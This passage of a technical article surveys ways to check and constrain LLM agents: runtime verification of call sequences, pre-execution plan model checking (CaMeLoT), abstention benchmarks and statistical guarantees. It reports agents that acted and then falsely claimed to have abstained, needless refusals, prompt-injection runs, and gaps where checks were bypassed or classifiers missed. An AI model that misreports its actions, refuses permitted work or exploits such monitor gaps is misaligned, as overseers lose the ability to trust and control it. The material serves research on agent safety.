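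Many systems add up a weighted score instead. Lavi's example is a platform that suspends accounts for abuse. Suppose its score gives 0.25 each to repeated automated flags, resemblance to known abuse, high model confidence and a check of the context, and the platform suspends an account at 0.7. An account with the first three scores 0.75, so the platform suspends it even though nobody has checked the context, such as whether someone else had taken over the owner's device. Under Right-to-Act, the missing check alone would prevent the suspension.

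Lavi proves that the two methods are not equivalent, and adds that no choice of weights can repair a score unless the score becomes a set of hard constraints. That exception is easy to meet. If W is the sum of all weights and θ the threshold, the other conditions cannot make up for a missing condition of weight w exactly when:

`w > W − θ`

Raising the threshold in the example to 0.8 is enough, because 0.25 is more than 0.2. A list of conditions is still easier to audit, because every refusal includes the condition that failed.

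The protocol does not specify which conditions to require or how to establish them. Someone must decide what counts as sufficient before "sufficient context" can be used as a predicate.

### Three checks and four verdicts

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that applies such rules to sequences of calls. The researchers tried it on simulated agents that organise medical evacuations, plan supply convoys and handle personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They reason that a single call rarely breaks a rule. Opening a channel to a partner's computer and storing a patient's record may each be fine, but together they can expose the record.

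The system makes three kinds of check:

- The temporal check looks for required events in the past, such as an authorisation within the last 12 hours.
- The spatial check uses a graph of places and data stores. A new channel between two stores adds an edge, and the check fails if a protected record could then reach a store where it is not allowed.
- The semantic check classifies text. It treats a record as protected if the record has an explicit marking or if its wording matches a list of cues.

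The temporal rules use past-time temporal logic, whose operators refer only to what has already happened. The monitor can therefore reach a final verdict on each rule at the moment of the call. However, the rules can't require that something eventually happens. For example, Kekatos and colleagues note that their system cannot express the requirement that a casualty eventually reach a surgical facility.

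Each check returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" marks a verdict that rests on a heuristic, such as the list of cues. The system takes the most severe verdict as the overall result. Under the default policy, it refuses a call only if the result is "violated", and passes a "presumably violated" call to a person. Under a stricter, precautionary policy, it refuses both. The record shows whether the verdict that stopped a call rested on a heuristic.

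To evaluate a call, the system applies it to a copy of its model of the world, checks the rules there and undoes the change. The real call runs only if the policy permits it.

### One deletion request at runtime

Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete the records of customers who closed their accounts more than a year ago. One of Kekatos and colleagues' temporal rules fits this case:

`always (delete last copy of r → once within the past 24 hours: retention release for r)`

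A retention release is permission to stop keeping a record. The printed rule does not link the release to a specific record, so the version here adds "for r". A spatial rule also requires at least one copy of each protected record to stay in an approved store.

As written, these rules conflict. The temporal rule permits deleting the last copy after a release, but the spatial rule never does. Since the most severe verdict wins, the agent could never fully erase a customer's data, even when the law requires it. An engineer can fix this by adding a guard, a condition that must hold before a rule applies. The guard on the spatial rule would be "there is no retention release for r". Adding a guard can remove refusals but cannot create new ones.

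With that guard in place, the default policy gives these results:

| Proposed deletion | Combined verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of two approved copies of a marked record | Satisfied | Runs |
| The last copy of a marked record, without a release | Violated | Refused |
| The last copy of an unmarked file that matches the cues, without a release | Presumably violated | Goes to a person |
| The last copy of an unmarked customer file that matches no cue, without a release | Presumably satisfied | Runs |
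| The last copy of a marked record, after a release | Satisfied | Runs |

The fourth deletion should not have run. The temporal rule was correct and the monitor applied it correctly, but the semantic check did not classify the file as a customer record.

### How the runtime checks performed

For the evacuation agent, the researchers wrote nine sequences of calls that break a rule and nine harmless ones.

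| Checks in use | Violations that succeeded | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| The best pair, spatial and semantic | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0% | 0% |
| Rules for single calls, with no memory of earlier ones | 67% | 33% |

The convoy agent had identical results, but its sequences were deliberate copies of the evacuation agent's, so they add little evidence.

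The 11% is a single sequence, which the default policy passed to a person. In two other sequences, only the semantic check detected the violation, and it did so by matching cues. By the system's own principle, these verdicts should also have been "presumably violated", but the default policy refused both calls outright, so the implementation apparently treats some cue-based verdicts as definite.

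Nine sequences are too few to support a precise rate, because even with no successes in nine attempts, the true rate could be as high as 30%. In a further 400 randomly varied scenarios for each agent, the full system missed no violations and refused nothing harmless, which lowers the upper limit to 1.8%. But the researchers wrote both the rules and the violations, and the scenarios were variations on only seven basic patterns. The temporal check has the best support, because an existing monitor called MonPoly flagged exactly the same violations.

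Kekatos and colleagues also measured what happens after a refusal. They simulated 400 evacuations using a scripted planner that did not have the data-sharing rules. Without the checker, the planner broke the rules in 77% of runs. With the checker, it never broke them, but it delivered the patient's record in 85% of runs instead of 100%. The checker refused at least one call in 308 runs. In 248 of these, the planner used the stated reason to find a permitted alternative. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so declining was the right outcome.

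In runs that contained a malicious instruction, the small language model Llama 3.2 3B reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 without the checker and in none of 12 with it. Even in runs without such an instruction, the checker refused 4.6 calls on average, although the model could replan after each refusal.

### Checking the plan before execution

A runtime check may refuse the last step of a long task after the agent has finished all the others. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any step runs. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which one language model writes a plan as a short program and a second, without tool access, reads untrusted text such as emails. CaMeL checks each tool call while the plan runs. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite-state model and uses the model checker nuXmv to test it against rules in branching-time logic.

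For the manager's request, the plan might be:

```
old = find_closed_accounts(older_than="1 year")
release = request_retention_release(records=old)
for r in old:
    delete_record(record=r)
send_report(records=old)
```

The corresponding rule is:

`AG (delete_record → request_retention_release called earlier)`

If the second line were missing, nuXmv would return a path that leads to a deletion without a request. CaMeLoT would turn this path into written feedback, and the language model would revise the plan before the agent searched for or deleted anything.

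CaMeLoT can check liveness properties because the plan contains future steps as well as past ones. One of its rules for a computer-security agent requires any plan that opens an incident ticket to eventually resolve or escalate it. Another requires the plan to eventually isolate the affected computer from the network, so a plan that does nothing fails the check.

The plan lists the tool calls but not their results, so the plan above meets its rule even though it would delete the records after the legal department refused the release. Nikolaou and colleagues' approval rule has the same form. It requires the agent to request approval before isolating a computer, and their example of a safe plan never checks the reply. This is safe only if the approval tool ends the plan when approval is refused. Otherwise the plan needs a line such as `if release.granted`, and the rule has to refer to that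 test.

| Question about the deletion | Can the plan check answer it? | Can the runtime check answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does every path request a release before deleting? | Yes | Only for the path taken |
| Did the legal department grant the release? | No | Yes |
| Is this the last copy? | No | Yes |
| Does the plan lead to a report? | Yes | No |

The two methods therefore complement each other, and CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's runtime checks. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies for AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. Most of the other six depend on facts available only at runtime.

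Loops can cause false alarms. A loop over a finite list always ends, but CaMeLoT's model allows any number of repetitions. Unless the model includes a fairness assumption, the loop could repeat forever, and a good plan would fail the rule that the agent eventually sends its report.

On 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack, CaMeL and CaMeLoT passed the same 42 plans and blocked the same 17. Another 22 plans ran under both systems but did not do what the user wanted. In the remaining 16 cases, only one system passed the plan. In total, CaMeLoT blocked up to 24 harmless tasks, though the researchers had switched off the repair step, which might have allowed some of them to run. The researchers also wrote seven faulty plans for the security agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The rules they chose go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this test shows that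 CaMeLoT has an extra capability but not how often that capability matters.

### From "forbidden" to a predicate

People who ask for a guarantee usually want to be sure that no forbidden call runs. This follows from two separate statements:

- `always (flagged(call) → not executed(call))`
- `always (forbidden(call) → flagged(call))`

The first concerns only software, and an engineer can prove it if every call passes the check. This condition needs its own test. When Kekatos and colleagues audited their system, they found that three of the five tools that store records bypassed the spatial check. They fixed this and added an automatic test that covers all five. Their system also now accepts a permission only if someone other than the agent issued it.

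The second statement depends on what "forbidden" means. If the rule forbids deletions from the table `customers`, `flagged` can be exact because the call includes the table's name. If the rule forbids deleting customer data wherever it is stored, a classifier or another language model has to judge each file, so the statement holds only with some error rate.

Small error rates add up over many calls. If a classifier misses 1% of forbidden calls, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 100 such calls runs is 63%. If 1 call in 1,000 is forbidden and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones, it produces about 20 false flags for each correct one. If people have to review every flag, they may fall behind, as Waymo's reviewers did. Right-to-Act can hold back even more legitimate actions if its conditions depend on classifiers. With five conditions that each wrongly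 fail 2% of the time, independently of one another, it holds back almost 10% of legitimate actions.

An engineer can make the second statement provable by widening `flagged`. If the checker treats every unmarked file as customer data, it needs no classifier and misses no unmarked customer record. CaMeLoT similarly treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted. A wider `flagged` causes more needless refusals and deferrals, which are often acceptable before an irreversible deletion but not every time an agent opens a file.

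The rule may also fail to express what its author meant. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of such agents. They regard translating requirements into formal language as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language had correct syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These are older models, so current systems may do better, and the benchmark tested planning problems rather than safety rules. As with the cars' definitions of a safe stop, model checking would not reveal that a rule had been mistranslated.

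CaMeLoT reduces the risk when it derives rules from a user's request. The language model can only fill in one of ten fixed patterns, such as "b only after a", and a separate program rejects any pattern that names an unknown tool. The resulting formula is always well formed, but it may not match what the user meant.

### How well models judge when not to act

No set of rules covers every case, so much still depends on whether the model itself recognises when it should not act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated environments with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a task the agent should carry out and a copy with a single change that means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, the request may lack a necessary detail, a tool may fail, or two sources may contradict each other.

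A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Another language model judges the agent's final answer. For tasks that change something, the test also checks the agent's tool calls.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks in a pair correct |
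|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The models did best when they lacked a suitable tool (67% of pairs correct on average) and worst when they met conflicting evidence (28%). They abstained no more reliably when a mistake would change data than when it would only produce a wrong report. In tasks where the reason to abstain emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that revealed it.

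Liu and colleagues sort the agents' behaviour on the should-abstain tasks into four types:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent abstained and said so.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but did not explain that it had abstained.
- In 19.7%, it simply carried out the task.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have abstained.

The last type is rare but especially misleading. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An external checker could have held back the cancellation, but only if someone had written a rule requiring a replacement flight to be available first.

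Claude Opus 4.7 failed 23.5% of the tasks in which the agent should act, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 9.5%. These figures are upper limits on needless refusal, because an agent can also fail by making a mistake. Still, they suggest that Opus did better on abstaining partly because it held back more often. Each model attempted each task only once. The study dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

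### Abstention as a message to a coordinator

A bare refusal from a sub-agent gives the agent that delegated the work little to act on. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained sub-agents to give a reason when they refuse. Their system answers questions from merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify. A coordinator passes each question to a smaller specialised model, which either answers it or returns one of four categories with a short explanation.

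| Category | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Ask the user what they meant |
| Insufficient input | Ask for the missing information |
| Missing capability | Explain the limit and suggest an alternative |
| Misrouting | Send the request to another sub-agent |

In the terms used here, the first two are deferrals and the others are ways of declining. A2A's `input-required` and `rejected` make a similar distinction but do not require a reason.

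Before the training, when a sub-agent was asked to find male customers aged 30 to 50, it searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old". It found none, and the assistant reported that there were no such customers. After the training, the sub-agent replied that it could not filter by gender or age.

The platform withholds those filters for privacy reasons, but the reply puts this restriction in the same category as a purely technical limit. A coordinator might therefore try another sub-agent, as the financial planner's host might after a rejection. A fifth category, "not permitted", would prevent this confusion.

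The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Almost all of the gain came from the sub-agent that selects groups of customers, where abstaining was the correct response to nearly a quarter of requests. Describing the four categories in the sub-agents' instructions, without training, achieved only 70.5%.

Human experts also reviewed 2,000 real queries. They agreed with 93% of the sub-agents' abstentions, but the sub-agents abstained in only 70% of the cases where they should have. Together with the reported overall accuracy of 93%, these figures imply that the sub-agents rarely abstained needlessly, doing so on just over 1% of the requests they could have handled. Xie and colleagues tested the method at a single company, where a missed abstention usually leads to a wrong report rather than an irreversible action.

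### Statistical guarantees in place of proof

If classifiers and language models have only error rates, one can at least measure those rates carefully. A typical statistical guarantee states that, with confidence 1 − δ, an estimated probability is within ε of the true one. A standard bound gives a sufficient number of independent runs:

`n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, about 18,400 runs are enough. This guarantee holds only for conditions like those of the test. If the vendor updates the model, the users change or someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause errors, the engineer has to measure again. A proof that the checker blocks every flagged call doesn't depend on the model or its users, so it remains valid after these changes.

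ProbGuard, one of the systems in Dantas and colleagues' survey, learns from past runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state from its present one, and intervenes before a rule is broken if the probability is too high. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to about 16 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65%. Because more than a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, ProbGuard is useful as an additional layer but could not replace a rule that must always hold.

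It is feasible to prove that flagged calls are blocked, so there is little reason to accept statistical evidence for that step. Statistics are often the only evidence available that calls are classified correctly. The difficult cases are irreversible actions that only a classifier can recognise. For these, it seems better to widen the formal rule and accept the extra deferrals than to rely on a low measured error rate, at least while such actions are rare enough for people to review.

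Blocking individual actions also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes its task safely. In one study in the survey, a checker stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they then took other unsafe actions. Another system, Agent-C, has the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain for seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on only one or two studies, so further work could change these figures considerably.
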